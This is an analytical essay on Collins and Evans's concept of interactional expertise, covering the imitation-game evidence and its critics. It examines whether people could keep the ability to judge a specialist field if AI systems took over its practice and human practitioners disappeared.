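# Whether interactional expertise survives without a human community of contributory experts

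## What interactional, contributory and meta-expertise are

Interactional expertise is an understanding of a specialist field that a person gains through long immersion in the talk of the people who work in it. Someone can have it without being able to do the work. If AI systems came to do that work better than any human, and the human specialists stopped practising and talking about their practice, could people still acquire this understanding, and could they still use it to judge who knows what they are talking about?

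The term "interactional expertise" comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, who needed it to address a political problem. By 2002, sociologists of science had spent three decades showing that people who aren't certified scientists can also have useful technical knowledge. Many wanted to open public decisions to these people, but nobody had said how far to go. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) called this the Problem of Extension. They proposed to solve it by distinguishing kinds of expertise and treating expertise as something a person really has or lacks, regardless of how others label them.

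Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise first meant knowing enough about a field to hold an interesting conversation with its specialists and write sociology about them. Its inventors have since made the definition much stricter, and it now means fluency in the field's language, together with the practical understanding that such fluency brings.

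### Talking physics without doing it

Collins's main example is himself. For more than forty years he has followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves, the faint stretching of space caused by events such as black-hole collisions. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), he describes an especially intense decade from the mid-1990s, when he went to most of the field's conferences around the world and emailed its members continually. By the late 1990s he found that he could discuss their physics with them at a technical level, although he had built no apparatus, done no calculations and helped to write no physics papers.

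An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish best illustrates this ability. Barish was director of LIGO, the American project that was building detectors with arms four kilometres long. Each detector is an interferometer, which sends laser light down two arms and compares the returning beams to detect tiny changes in length. The team had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, held that nobody understood the noise in the prototype well enough to go ahead with the big machines, which were to cost $100 million. Collins argued Spero's case.

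Barish's reply seemed decisive. The prototype had already reached a sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and the new arms would be a hundred times longer, which would by itself supply the missing factor of a hundred. So, he argued, no unknown source of noise could be large enough to make the project fail, and the remaining work was engineering.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints the transcript with Collins's notes. At one point, Collins stops and invites the reader to work out what he should say next. Readers who have followed everything so far but cannot work this out have less interactional expertise than he has, however well they feel they understand the physics.

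Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", that is, set up so that light leaving the instrument goes back in. It had not. He then asked why the big detector would need power recycling if extra length was enough. Barish explained that longer arms need more light to reduce shot noise, the flicker that comes from light arriving as separate photons. So the big detector would have to run in a configuration that had not been fully explored with the prototype. Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but that would be technical noise, which is dull and laborious to remove, and he was ruling out unknown fundamental noise. Collins answered that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had seen unexpected noise appear whenever the configuration changed.

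Collins did not win the argument, and he does not claim that he did. Barish kept his view and had to act on it and answer for it, whereas Collins's opinion had no practical consequences. Collins also took much of his argument from Spero and Vogt. His skill lay in quickly recognising which point answered which while arguing with someone who ran the project. That skill has limits. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he ended up disagreeing with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

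People acquire interactional expertise slowly. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, trace the stages that Collins and Evans set out in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). The newcomer starts with interview questions, moves on to discussion and ends in easy conversation. The specialists begin to take the newcomer's criticisms seriously, and eventually they want to hear what the newcomer has learned from other specialists.

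*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) contains a story that fits that last stage. TAMA, a Japanese detector, had unexplained noise, and many physicists blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host in Tokyo told him this was wrong, because one could knock or shake the tube without disturbing the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager Gary Sanders repeated the scattered-light explanation to Collins, who talked him out of it.

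Few people with interactional expertise are outsiders like Collins. A detector needs many specialists, who can each do one or two of the jobs involved and coordinate by talking about the jobs they cannot do. Collins and Evans therefore came to think that every contributory expert must also have interactional expertise. They call someone who has mastered a field's language but none of its practices a special interactional expert. Examples are non-playing sports coaches and the better science journalists, while managers of big technical projects are a borderline case.

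### What the talk carries

Collins and Evans think that a specialist language contains more than the statements anyone can get from a book. It is also full of tacit knowledge, which people have and use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The standard example is riding a bicycle, and a less obvious one is knowing which papers to ignore.

In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed early detections of gravitational waves, published a paper with a colleague linking those detections to bursts of gamma rays. It appeared in a physics journal and looked like physics, but the gravitational-wave community ignored it. Someone steeped in the physicists' conversation would know this without being told, but an outsider could not learn it from the journals, however diligently they read. Collins and Evans use the case to set a lower limit on what counts as interactional expertise. They apply the same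 limit to parents who rejected the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over a supposed link to autism. Those parents had every reason to care, and many engaged deeply with the issue, but they could not tell a paper that specialists took seriously from a cranky or outdated one.

Collins calls the talk that grows out of a particular set of practices, such as tennis or gravitational-wave physics, a practice language. His account starts from Peter Winch's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a group's ways of acting and speaking are two aspects of a "form of life", and neither makes sense without the other. Collins accepts this for groups, but he argues that an individual can gain a full understanding of a practice through its language alone. He now calls this the separation principle.

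He first argued this in the 1990s, against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the example was a talking lion. Dreyfus thought that lions could not share our concept of a chair because their knees bend the wrong way. Collins replied that this was true of lions as a society. A single lion cub with the gift of speech, brought up among people who sit, would learn to talk about chairs as they do. His later example is a person blind and in a wheelchair from birth who spends years in intensive conversation with tennis players. That person, he suggests, could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, though there would be no tennis language to learn if nobody played. (Collins and Evans also suspect that a practice language decays in anyone who loses touch with practitioners' talk, a claim they say needs testing.)

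Collins and Evans use "understand" narrowly, to mean understanding that shows up in conversation, in answers to questions and in technical judgements. It doesn't include physical skills such as serving a ball, which nobody learns by talking about them.

The strongest version of the idea is the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person with the highest attainable interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. The researchers who proposed it offer it as a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, a risky claim put forward so that others can try to refute it. They admit that in 2007 they did not really believe it. It is also hard to test because the conditions for a fair test are rare. A failure counts against it only if the person had every chance to learn the language, and a success counts for it only if the person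 learned from talk alone.

### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an adaptation of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge from the target group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which. If the pretender comes from a group that is immersed in the target group's talk, judges should do little better than guess. Swapping the two groups' roles provides a comparison, because often only one group is immersed in the other's talk.

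Colour-blind people, for example, spend their lives among people who see colours and talk about them, while most people who see colours know little about being colour-blind. Collins and Evans began with this case in 2004. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges could not pick out the colour-blind person from conversation about colour. People with perfect pitch grow up among people who lack it, so the prediction is that they should find it easy to pass as one of them. Collins's 2016 survey describes both results as going the expected way but gives no percentages, and the groups were small.

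Then Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions and emailed them, through a go-between, to Collins and a second physicist. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. Jim Giles reported the experiment in *Nature* in July 2006, and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), which drew on the *Nature* piece, gives the same verdicts. Some retellings exaggerate the result. OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* wrongly reports that seven of the nine judges chose Collins.

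The result of the real test is suggestive, but the test had only one pretender, one physicist to compare him with, and seven questions. A judge may be unable to decide because the two answers are equally expert, or because the questions would not separate an expert from a good amateur. Collins and Evans acknowledge other limits. They banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked anything personal, such as who supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers edited the dialogues to remove giveaways of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance.

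The ban on mathematics looks like the test's biggest concession, given how much of physics is mathematics. Collins partly answers this by noting that the committees he watched deciding technical matters, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, did no calculations in their meetings. They talked, and at most someone reported the result of a calculation. If so, the test covers the part of physics where much of the judging happens. It doesn't show whether someone could spot a bad calculation behind a confident report.

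Plaisance and Kennedy raise a different worry, that passing the imitation game has become the definition of interactional expertise and that this excludes people with something to offer. They would return to the looser wording of 2002. Collins and Evans deny that anyone has to pass, and point out that most of their results are group averages, which can't be used to judge an individual. But they refuse to loosen the definition, because then any campaigner with strong views could claim to have interactional expertise. They would rather ask how long a person has spent among the specialists, and what kinds of question that person would still get wrong.

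Their most demanding experiment tested whether blind people could pass as sighted, and sighted people as blind. They expected the strong hypothesis to fail, but it held. Blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for sighted people passing as blind. In one exchange, a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can tell whether a tennis ball has touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. The blind participant answered that tennis players are seldom in line with the line, and that even a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre away. This answer is unlikely to have come from memory, because the blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood and the organisers had told the judges to ask only about adult life.

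A later experiment points the other way. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud about crossing a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the transcripts one at a time and called each genuine or fake. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with the blind, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

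The researchers scored judges on a scale where zero means guessing and higher is better. As expected, blind judges caught sighted pretenders fairly well, scoring 0.94. But sighted judges also caught blind pretenders, scoring 0.67, although Collins and Evans's earlier findings had led the researchers to expect guessing. Only the blind judges failed to tell blind pretenders from sighted speakers. Surprisingly, mobility specialists were not significantly better than other sighted judges at spotting someone faking blindness, despite their contact with blind people.

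None of the judges was very good, and together they were right in 59 per cent of 7,072 judgements. The design also differs from the original in ways that matter. Judges could not ask their own questions, although this should have made pretenders harder to catch and so, if anything, strengthens the finding. The blind speakers always gave their honest account first and the sighted speakers always pretended first, which may have affected the transcripts.

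The biggest difference is that seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth. Collins now limits his claims to people cut off from a practice since early in life, because he thinks some conditions present at birth may change how the brain develops. These seven therefore fall outside his current hypothesis. That limit may be reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. It also leaves the 86 per cent as good evidence for a narrower claim than the one about the tennis fan in the wheelchair.

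### Whether understanding needs practice

The street-crossing result fits Dreyfus's view that people become experts through their bodies, by doing a thing until they master it, and that someone who has never done it cannot really understand it. Selinger and Mix, in *On interactional expertise*, likewise argue that Collins misunderstands embodiment. They add that he stretches the category of interactional expertise so far that activists, sociologists, critics and science administrators all count as equals in knowledge.

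Much of this dispute concerns Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet spoke fluently and well. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus because she was fluent despite having hardly any use of her body. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that she did have a body, with a front and a back and the ordinary senses of where things are, and that she could extrapolate from it. In 2016, Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins and Evans, developed this reply with Francisco Lima. They pointed out that Madeleine was a daughter and a friend, that people fed, washed and carried her, and that she knew hunger, thirst and affection at first hand.

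In their reply, Collins and Evans accept for the sake of argument that Madeleine is poor evidence for the claim that a person needs almost no body at all, but they do not accept that this bears on interactional expertise. Madeleine talked about more than food and washing. She had opinions about other people's lives that she could never have led herself, and it is hard to see where those opinions came from if not from conversation.

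Ribeiro and Lima also have a more practical objection. They distinguish learning from talk alone, learning from talk while watching the work, and learning by doing it, and argue that the type of immersion determines how much a person can understand. They found no example of anyone gaining interactional expertise from talk alone, and Collins himself had spent years around laboratories. Their fieldwork includes trainees who found it helpful to see their future workplace, and translators who felt getting close to the work improved their grasp of it.

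Collins and Evans answer that being near the work can help someone learn a field without being necessary. Anyone trying to learn a field will get as near to the work as they can, so ordinary cases can never show whether they needed to, which is why Collins and Evans tested blind people. They also point out that a visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees only miles of concrete cover, some fat insulated tubes and a control room full of screens, most of which Collins still cannot read. He got mainly conversation from such visits. Even at TAMA, the one place where the apparatus itself taught him something, he cannot remember whether he shook the tube or only heard about it. Sanders, who certainly had not shaken it, changed his mind because of a description.

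Collins and Evans give the example of Francis Halzen, who directs the IceCube neutrino detector at the South Pole but has never been there. He often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built the components, but he went to talk to the engineers. They concede that his example proves nothing.

The better argument is about the division of labour. No one on a project the size of LIGO can do more than a small part of the work, yet people there constantly judge and fit in with work they could not do themselves. If people could understand only what they practised, such projects could not run. This seems right, and it shows that people can understand many practices they have never tried. It does not show that a person could do so without any related practice. LIGO's specialists each have a trade of their own to extrapolate from, as Madeleine had her body. The blindness game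 and the street-crossing study support different conclusions about that stronger claim.

Both camps need somebody to be doing the work. Dreyfus, and Ribeiro and Lima, hold that the person who wants to understand must do at least some of it, while Collins and Evans hold that other people can do it, provided they talk.

### Judging experts

Meta-expertise is the ability to judge experts and their claims. It divides according to what the judge goes on. Some judgements rest on knowing the subject. Others rest on knowing people: whether a speaker seems evasive, or has a reputation for cutting corners. Harry Collins and Martin Weinel call the second sort, in *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), by the name in their title, because it turns social knowledge into a verdict on a technical matter. A set of reader's notes on *Rethinking Expertise*, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), files these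 social forms as external and the forms that need real understanding as internal. The full list has five entries:

- Ubiquitous discrimination: judging experts with the everyday social sense that people also use on politicians and salespeople. It needs no knowledge of the field's content.
- Local discrimination: judging experts through personal knowledge of the people and institutions around you. It needs no knowledge of the field's content.
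- Technical connoisseurship: judging work through experience of a field's standards of judgement, without having its skills, as a good art critic does. It needs knowledge of the field's content.
- Downward discrimination: judging someone who knows less about the field than you do. It needs knowledge of the field's content.
- Referred expertise: bringing experience of one field to bear on another. It needs knowledge of content, but of the field the judge comes from.

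Interactional expertise is missing from the list because it is expertise in a subject, but it allows people who have never done a kind of work to judge that work on its content. Peer reviewers have seldom practised the exact technique in the paper under review, and Collins and Evans think peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise. Collins and Weinel know of only one way to acquire a field's tacit knowledge, which is sustained social contact with the group that has it. In their view, people without that contact cannot make technical judgements of their own and can only judge the experts.

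## The argument that interactional expertise lapses without human practitioners

If people can learn to make technical judgements only by spending years among a field's specialists, nobody new can learn once the specialists are gone. This hardly mattered while new physicists replaced those who retired, but AI is a reason to consider what would happen if nobody replaced them.

Collins would once have rejected the question. In the 1990s he held that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them, and as late as 2016 he called fluent speech a distant dream in the real world of computing. Machines now speak fluently and do a good deal of specialist work. This section therefore combines his ideas with a supposition he never made, that AI outperforms every human in a field. The resulting argument is a reconstruction. Collins and Evans state some of its premises, one of them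 tentatively, but do not draw its conclusion.

1. People acquire interactional expertise in a field only through immersion in the talk of its practitioners.
2. That talk stays informative only while practice feeds it.
3. Once AI outperforms every human practitioner, people stop practising.
4. So no informative talk remains for anyone to learn from.
5. Judging work in the field requires interactional expertise.
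6. So human meta-expertise in that field lapses.

The argument applies only to work that AI could take over. Collins and Evans also describe a "ubiquitous" interactional expertise, such as the understanding that men and women gain of each other's lives through conversation. AI does not threaten this kind, because people will still live as men and women however capable machines become.

Step 1 has the most evidence behind it. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. They had detailed published instructions, but none of them got a laser to work without spending time with people who had already built one. These scientists wanted to build something, which takes more than understanding it, but their trouble shows how much the written instructions left out. (Collins had no reason to specify that the practitioners must be human, because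 there were no others.)

### Why talk might need practice

Step 2, the dependence claim, has much thinner support. Collins and Evans give it a few sentences. They start with the claim that societies cannot form and develop unless people constantly use and refresh both the language and the practices. From this they suggest that interactional expertise on its own is "parasitical", and that an individual's practice language would "atrophy, or become distorted" without continual contact with the talk of people who do the work. They add that the idea needs philosophical and practical testing.

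Strictly, this claim is about one person who loses contact with a working community. If Collins had stopped going to conferences in 2005, the physicists would have carried on without him, and his talk would have fallen behind theirs. The lapse argument is about a community in which everybody has stopped practising, so there is no newer human talk to fall behind. Extending the claim to that case requires the broader premise about societies, which Collins and Evans assert there without much argument.

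That premise, which Collins has long held, is the separation principle as it applies to groups. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he tied a community's language to the kind of bodies its members have. Collins and Evans note that Collins does not think a disembodied species could develop a culture like ours.

In later work, Collins adds a thought experiment. He draws a field as a group of numbered specialists. Each has a hammer and anvil, which stand for a practical skill, and the waves between the specialists stand for their shared language. A smiling figure among them has no tools but has learned the language by talking to everyone. Collins then imagines a group of only smiling figures. He argues that they could not develop a practice language however long they talked, because there would be no practice for it to contain.

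This seems right about where practice languages come from, but we learn much less from it about how long they last. Smiling figures who had never met a specialist would have nothing to say about gravitational waves, but ones who had spent thirty years among specialists could still say plenty the day after the last specialist left. We can't tell from the thought experiment whether their pupils could do the same fifty years later.

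A better reason to expect decline is that practitioners can test what people say. Collins could talk Gary Sanders out of the scattered-light explanation for the noise in the Japanese detector because someone could knock the tube and see that nothing happened. If nobody could knock the tube, people might repeat that explanation indefinitely, and the most senior or most fluent speaker would probably win the argument. Practice also gives people new things to talk about, so a community that only talked would stop getting new material at once, though its mistakes would probably build up slowly. Its talk should therefore be most reliable on matters that practitioners had settled long before they stopped, and least reliable on those they were still arguing about.

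An imitation game could test part of this. Researchers could see whether current practitioners can identify people who left the field five, ten and twenty years ago. Some questions would have to concern matters settled before any of them left. Otherwise the game would mostly detect who had missed recent developments, not who had lost fluency in the field's language. This would still test only individuals who had left a field that others continue to practise. To test the claim about whole communities, researchers would need a practice that people had given up but continued to discuss.

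### Goddiksen's challenge

The philosopher Mads Goddiksen has directly challenged the dependence claim. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), he called the distinction between interactional and contributory expertise a fruitful tool, but found substantial inconsistencies and needless vagueness in how Collins and Evans used it. The sociologists Reyes-Galindo and Duarte gave the fullest reply in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (2015), where they set out his reasoning before rejecting it.

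Goddiksen starts with how people become scientists. Practising researchers teach undergraduate physics, but students often deal more with teaching assistants, who are more likely to be what he calls advanced interactional experts. As students specialise, they pick up some of the language of neighbouring fields, and they learn the tricks of the trade through theoretical and practical exercises. He concludes that people sometimes gain interactional expertise without substantial contact with contributory experts. He also sees "no principled reason" why someone could not gain a basic level of it from the research literature alone.

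If Goddiksen is right, practitioners could pass their understanding to people who only talk about the practice, and those people could pass it on to others. Step 1 would then be false as stated, and the main question would become how much understanding is lost each time it is passed on.

Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede more than one might expect. They divide tacit knowledge into three sorts, following Collins:

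- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but for some reason haven't, such as the step in a physics problem that isn't obvious. A student can get it from classmates, from a teaching assistant or through dogged persistence.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is embodied skill. They include in it the "physical intuition" that physicists get from solving many problems, and they allow that in principle a person could acquire it alone.
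- Collective tacit knowledge is what a social group maintains, including its sense of which papers are relevant or outdated and which questions are worth asking. People can acquire it only through immersion in the group.

They think Goddiksen's students would lack collective tacit knowledge. They cite Collins's remark that he would be more likely than a partly socialised graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not a relevant solution. They also describe technically competent outsiders who try to contribute to physics without joining the community. The harder these people try, the more likely physicists are to treat them as cranks.

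Collins and Evans reply that teaching assistants do have expertise, but in "science-as-taught-in-classrooms" rather than in frontier research. In a footnote, they call Goddiksen's challenge to the dependence claim unconvincing and refer the reader to the same point about classrooms.

Both replies count against the idea that a classroom is enough, but neither shows that a practice language decays without practitioners. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte define collective tacit knowledge as belonging to a social group, but their definition doesn't require the group to be practising. Retired physicists who kept arguing with one another and let newcomers join in could offer plenty of immersion. Goddiksen's example doesn't show that the language can survive without practice either, because his teaching assistants work in universities full of researchers who can correct what they say. The claim that interactional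 expertise depends on practitioners therefore remains plausible but untested.

It also shows a danger in defending step 1 by definition. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte treat immersion as essential to the meaning of interactional expertise. If the definition also requires that immersion to be among practitioners, step 1 can't be false, but the conclusion matters less, because people might have an equally useful understanding under another name. The conclusion is worrying only if step 1 is a factual claim that people can't gain as good an understanding any other way.

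### Being outperformed and stopping work

Nothing in Collins and Evans supports step 3, and it does not follow from the supposition about AI. People practise a field for many reasons, and being the best available is seldom one of them. Most physicists work in the field without being the best at it, and people kept playing chess after computers overtook them. Step 3 also requires that people do the work mainly because somebody needs the result and will pay for it, and that nobody will pay a human for a worse result. This may be true of tax accounting, but it is less obviously true of mathematics and is false of tennis.

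Step 3 depends on what counts as practising. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that they have never found a clean boundary between interactional and contributory expertise. Literary critics are one difficult case. Peer reviewers and committee members are another, since they are mainly interactional experts but clearly contribute to the field. Collins, Evans and Weinel find this philosophically irritating but of no practical importance. It would matter a great deal in a field where AI did the research, because people might still choose the problems, review the results and decide what to fund. If that counts as practice, step 3 fails even though no human does an experiment or a calculation. If it doesn't, the field has no human practitioners left, even if many well-informed people still work in it.

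Conversely, people can keep doing hands-on work that adds little to a field's language. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe laboratories in palaeoclimatology, the study of past climates, where technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples for mass spectrometers. They can do this well without understanding the theory. Duarte found that only contributions that require command of the field's language, such as interpreting the data, lead to authorship of papers. If AI took over the interpretation and left people to wash the cores, human practice would continue in a sense, but a newcomer could spend years among the technicians without learning to judge a claim about past climate.

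AI is also unlikely to overtake a whole field at once. Collins describes expertise as "fractal", with small domains inside larger ones. Gravitational-wave physicists include interferometer builders, who include the designers of mirror suspensions. If AI took over only mirror suspension, the remaining physicists would still have to fit their work to the new designs and would go on talking about suspensions, though with less authority. Step 3 is more plausible if AI takes over a whole domain than if it takes over one specialty, because no neighbouring specialists would remain to keep up the conversation.

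Practitioners who don't talk about what they do are no help to a learner either. Collins's example is front-line combat. He wonders why young people still volunteer for war when so many others have experienced its horror, and suggests that the talk they would need to understand it may not exist. Soldiers seem reluctant to describe the worst of it to people who weren't there, and much of the public language of war is jingoistic. Other groups, such as criminal gangs and the very rich, talk among themselves but often keep outsiders away. People could therefore lose access to a field's language while humans were still practising it, if the last practitioners were few, secretive or tired of explaining.

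### What it would mean for expertise to lapse

"Lapse" can refer to several different losses, which need not come together.

One possible result is that nobody new can acquire interactional expertise once there are no practitioners, because the conversation in which people learn it has ended. Those who already have the expertise keep their understanding, so it would disappear over decades as they die. Steps 1 and 4, taken at face value, lead to this result.

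Interactional expertise could also lapse because the people who already have it go stale. Collins and Evans describe this most directly in their remark about atrophy and distortion, and it could happen within a single career. They also give an example of outdated contributory expertise. When President Thabo Mbeki decided not to distribute anti-retroviral drugs to pregnant women in South Africa, he drew on the views of Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two eminent scientists whose expertise, in Collins and Evans's judgement, was out of date. The example shows how much harm stale expertise can do. It is weaker evidence that expertise decays from lack of contact, because a scientist can also reject a consensus he fully understands. There were also working HIV researchers who could say who was out of date. If every human practitioner had stopped, the people who had gone stale would have no current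 human colleagues to compare themselves with.

The language may also survive intact but no longer describe the best work. Suppose a group of retired chemists kept up their conversation so well that a newcomer could learn from them everything chemists knew in 2030. By 2060, AI systems might be using methods the chemists had no words for. The newcomer would have real interactional expertise in human chemistry and could probably spot bad work in it at once, but would be little better than an outsider at judging what the AI systems were doing. This loss doesn't require the dependence claim to be true. It can happen even if talk never decays and some people still practise in the old way, provided the AI's practice moves far enough from theirs. It may not happen in a field that hardly changes.

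All these losses would probably be gradual. Collins and Evans say that acquiring expertise must involve stages between a novice's halting speech and an expert's fluency. There is no reason to think people would lose it more abruptly.

### A field without recruits

To illustrate the timing, suppose a field has 1,000 practitioners spread evenly across 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year and 25 recruits replace them. AI then overtakes them all and recruitment stops. Suppose nobody leaves early and each practitioner lives for 20 years after retiring. After *t* years, 1,000 − 25*t* practitioners are still working.

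| Years since recruitment stopped | Practitioners at work | Shortest career among them | Retired practitioners alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | under a year | 500 |
| 20 | 500 | 20 years | 500 |
| 35 | 125 | 35 years | 500 |
| 40 | 0 | none | 500 |
| 60 | 0 | none | 0 |

A woman of 30 who set out in year 35 to do what Collins did would have five years before the last practitioner retired. Collins and Evans say that a regular fieldworker's immersion lasts one or two years and that Collins's own lasted about ten, so she would have time to learn a lot, though perhaps not to reach his level.

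Her teachers all have at least 35 years' experience. The lack of beginners is probably a handicap for her, since practitioners say many things aloud only when they have a beginner to train. If the field began as 50 specialisms of 20 people each, and the retirements fall at random, three or four specialisms will already be empty in year 35, and about 18 will be empty in year 38. These gaps may matter more than the falling headcount, because a practice language lets specialists fit in with work they can't do themselves. She could hear about the empty specialisms only from people in neighbouring ones or from retired members.

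By year 40, she would understand human practice as it was known to people who had trained before AI overtook them. She would know about the old controversies, and she would know whose results people trusted and which papers they ignored. She might well pass an imitation game with her own teachers as judges. How much she knew about the AI systems' 40 years of work would depend on whether her teachers had used and checked the systems' results. If they had, she could have learned a good deal about them, but if they had carried on in their own way, she would have learned almost nothing.

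She would also still have 500 retired practitioners to talk to in year 40, and the last of them would not die until year 60. If the dependence claim is true, their talk gets worse over time, but nobody knows how quickly. Interactional expertise in the field would end soon after year 40 if their talk loses half its value every three years, but it would last another generation if that takes thirty.

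By year 70 she would be 65 and could be teaching pupils who had never met anyone who had done the work. She would be in the position of Goddiksen's teaching assistant, but with no researchers nearby to correct her. Nobody has shown how much her pupils would understand.

The example relies heavily on the assumption that recruitment falls to zero. If five people joined the field each year, it would eventually reach 200 practitioners and stay at that size for as long as recruitment continued at that rate.

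### Which judgements depend on interactional expertise

Step 5 is too broad as it stands. Collins and colleagues list the ways people can contribute to a technical decision and classify several as not requiring interactional expertise. One protester against genetically modified crops argued that the crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers. A little general science is enough to see the mistake, so step 5 has to be limited to harder cases.

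Some of those cases resemble ordinary judgements of character. Gravitational-wave scientists decide whether to believe an experimenter's results partly by considering whether they have worked with him before, whether he has a history of failures, how he presents his findings, and the size and prestige of his university. An outsider could collect much of this information, but Collins and colleagues hold that only someone socialised into the field can use it to make a sound technical judgement, so they class this ability with interactional expertise. The ability would be especially hard to maintain after human practitioners had gone, because there would also be no reputations to learn about.

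Deciding which experts a problem calls for also requires technical understanding. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists treated this as a question of how long radioactive isotopes last and how they behave in soil and vegetation, which gave them no reason to consult the farmers. But the problem was how to keep sheep on radioactive hills, and the farmers knew about keeping sheep. Politicians, the public and scientists have all often set up such questions badly. Collins and colleagues argue that the task should be entrusted to a group of contributory experts from the field and well-informed social scientists.

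They call this group "The Owls" because an owl can turn its head to look in opposite directions, and the group would look at both the science and the sociology of science. The Owls would also report how strong the scientific consensus was, so that politicians could not misrepresent it. In the South African case, Mbeki pointed to disputes on the internet as proof that scientists disagreed about anti-retroviral drugs. Martin Weinel argues that this controversy was not authentic, and that a social scientist familiar with HIV research in the late 1990s could have said so. Both the Owls and Weinel's social scientist depend on a community of working human experts. If the lapse argument is right, the remedy that Collins and his colleagues propose for bad technical advice stops working once AI has replaced that community.

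Most people would notice the loss only indirectly, because they have no interactional expertise in most fields. The reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* for American Scientist thought the idea promising but complained that it does not tell a juror, a voter or a patient how to decide. Such people already rely on reviewers, committees, journalists and other experts to judge for them. Step 6 is best read as a claim about the much smaller group who do this judging. If they can no longer assess the work, everyone who relies on them must judge AI systems by outward signs such as track record, or take them on trust.

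Replies to the argument deny different steps. People who think we could learn a field by talking with AI systems deny step 1, if "practitioners" there means human ones. They can accept that human practice will end and still reject step 4, because the AI systems would be practising and talking. People who think a few humans would carry on practising deny step 3, and add that a few are enough to keep the talk informative. People who think we can judge AI work by its results, or by other signs that require no fluency in the field, deny step 5 and can accept the first four.

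## The view that people could learn from AI systems instead

If every human mathematician retired and AI systems carried on the mathematics, a group that does the work and talks about it would still exist, which is all the dependence claim requires. AI systems already prove theorems and write software, and they will explain their work to anyone who asks. In Collins's drawing of a field, AI systems would replace the people with hammers and anvils, but the smiling figure with no tools could still be a person.

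This reply also answers the best reason for expecting talk to decay without practice. Retired physicists who argue about noise in a detector can't knock the tube to find out who is right. AI systems that ran the detector could, and their work would keep giving them new things to report. They would also be easier to approach than most specialists, since someone learning operator theory could ask them beginner's questions at any hour and keep asking for years.

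The weak point of this view is the assumption that people can learn the language of practitioners who aren't human. Collins has written about almost the same question, but with lions and aliens as his examples rather than AI systems.

### Lions and heptapods

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, asks how far people can understand other human communities and non-human creatures. He had earlier thought they could understand a great deal, because learning depended on whom the learner lived among, not on the shape of the learner's body. Besides the lion cub that learns to talk about chairs, he had imagined a human baby who grows up among lions and learns "lionese" without being able to do what lions do.

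In 2020 Collins took much of this back. He no longer thinks a lion might learn to talk if it were brought up properly. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, surrounded by as much talk as babies are, but they don't acquire language or our ideas about nakedness and toilets. People have raised chimpanzees and tried to teach them to speak or sign, with very limited success. Collins concludes that the brain sets the limit and that the body matters because it shaped the brain. Human speech evolved alongside upright walking, opposable thumbs, cooked food and a rich social life. Madeleine could hardly use her own body, but unlike lions and computers, she inherited a brain that her human ancestors' bodies had shaped.

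The heptapods are seven-limbed aliens from the film *Arrival*. In Collins's version they speak a language called Cloud, and some of them specialise in {thargitational force control}, which he puts in curly brackets because no Earth language has an exact translation. A sociologist goes to live with them. If Cloud merely uses frequencies that humans can't hear or produce, the difficulty is technical, because a device could convert them. If heptapods communicate "thargitronically", by some means that human brains can't detect or decode, living among them won't help, however long the sociologist stays. The sociologist might also fail because a heptapod's brain has far more capacity than ours, or because it has a different structure. A difference in structure can be an obstacle even for the more powerful brain. Our brains are more powerful than a dog's, but we probably can't comprehend a world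 in which smell matters as much as it does to a dog.

Children learn their first language without translating it from another, and Collins thinks an adult can likewise become fluent in a language whose concepts have no equivalent in their own. If an AI system has a mathematical concept with no human name, that need not stop people from picking it up by using it in conversation.

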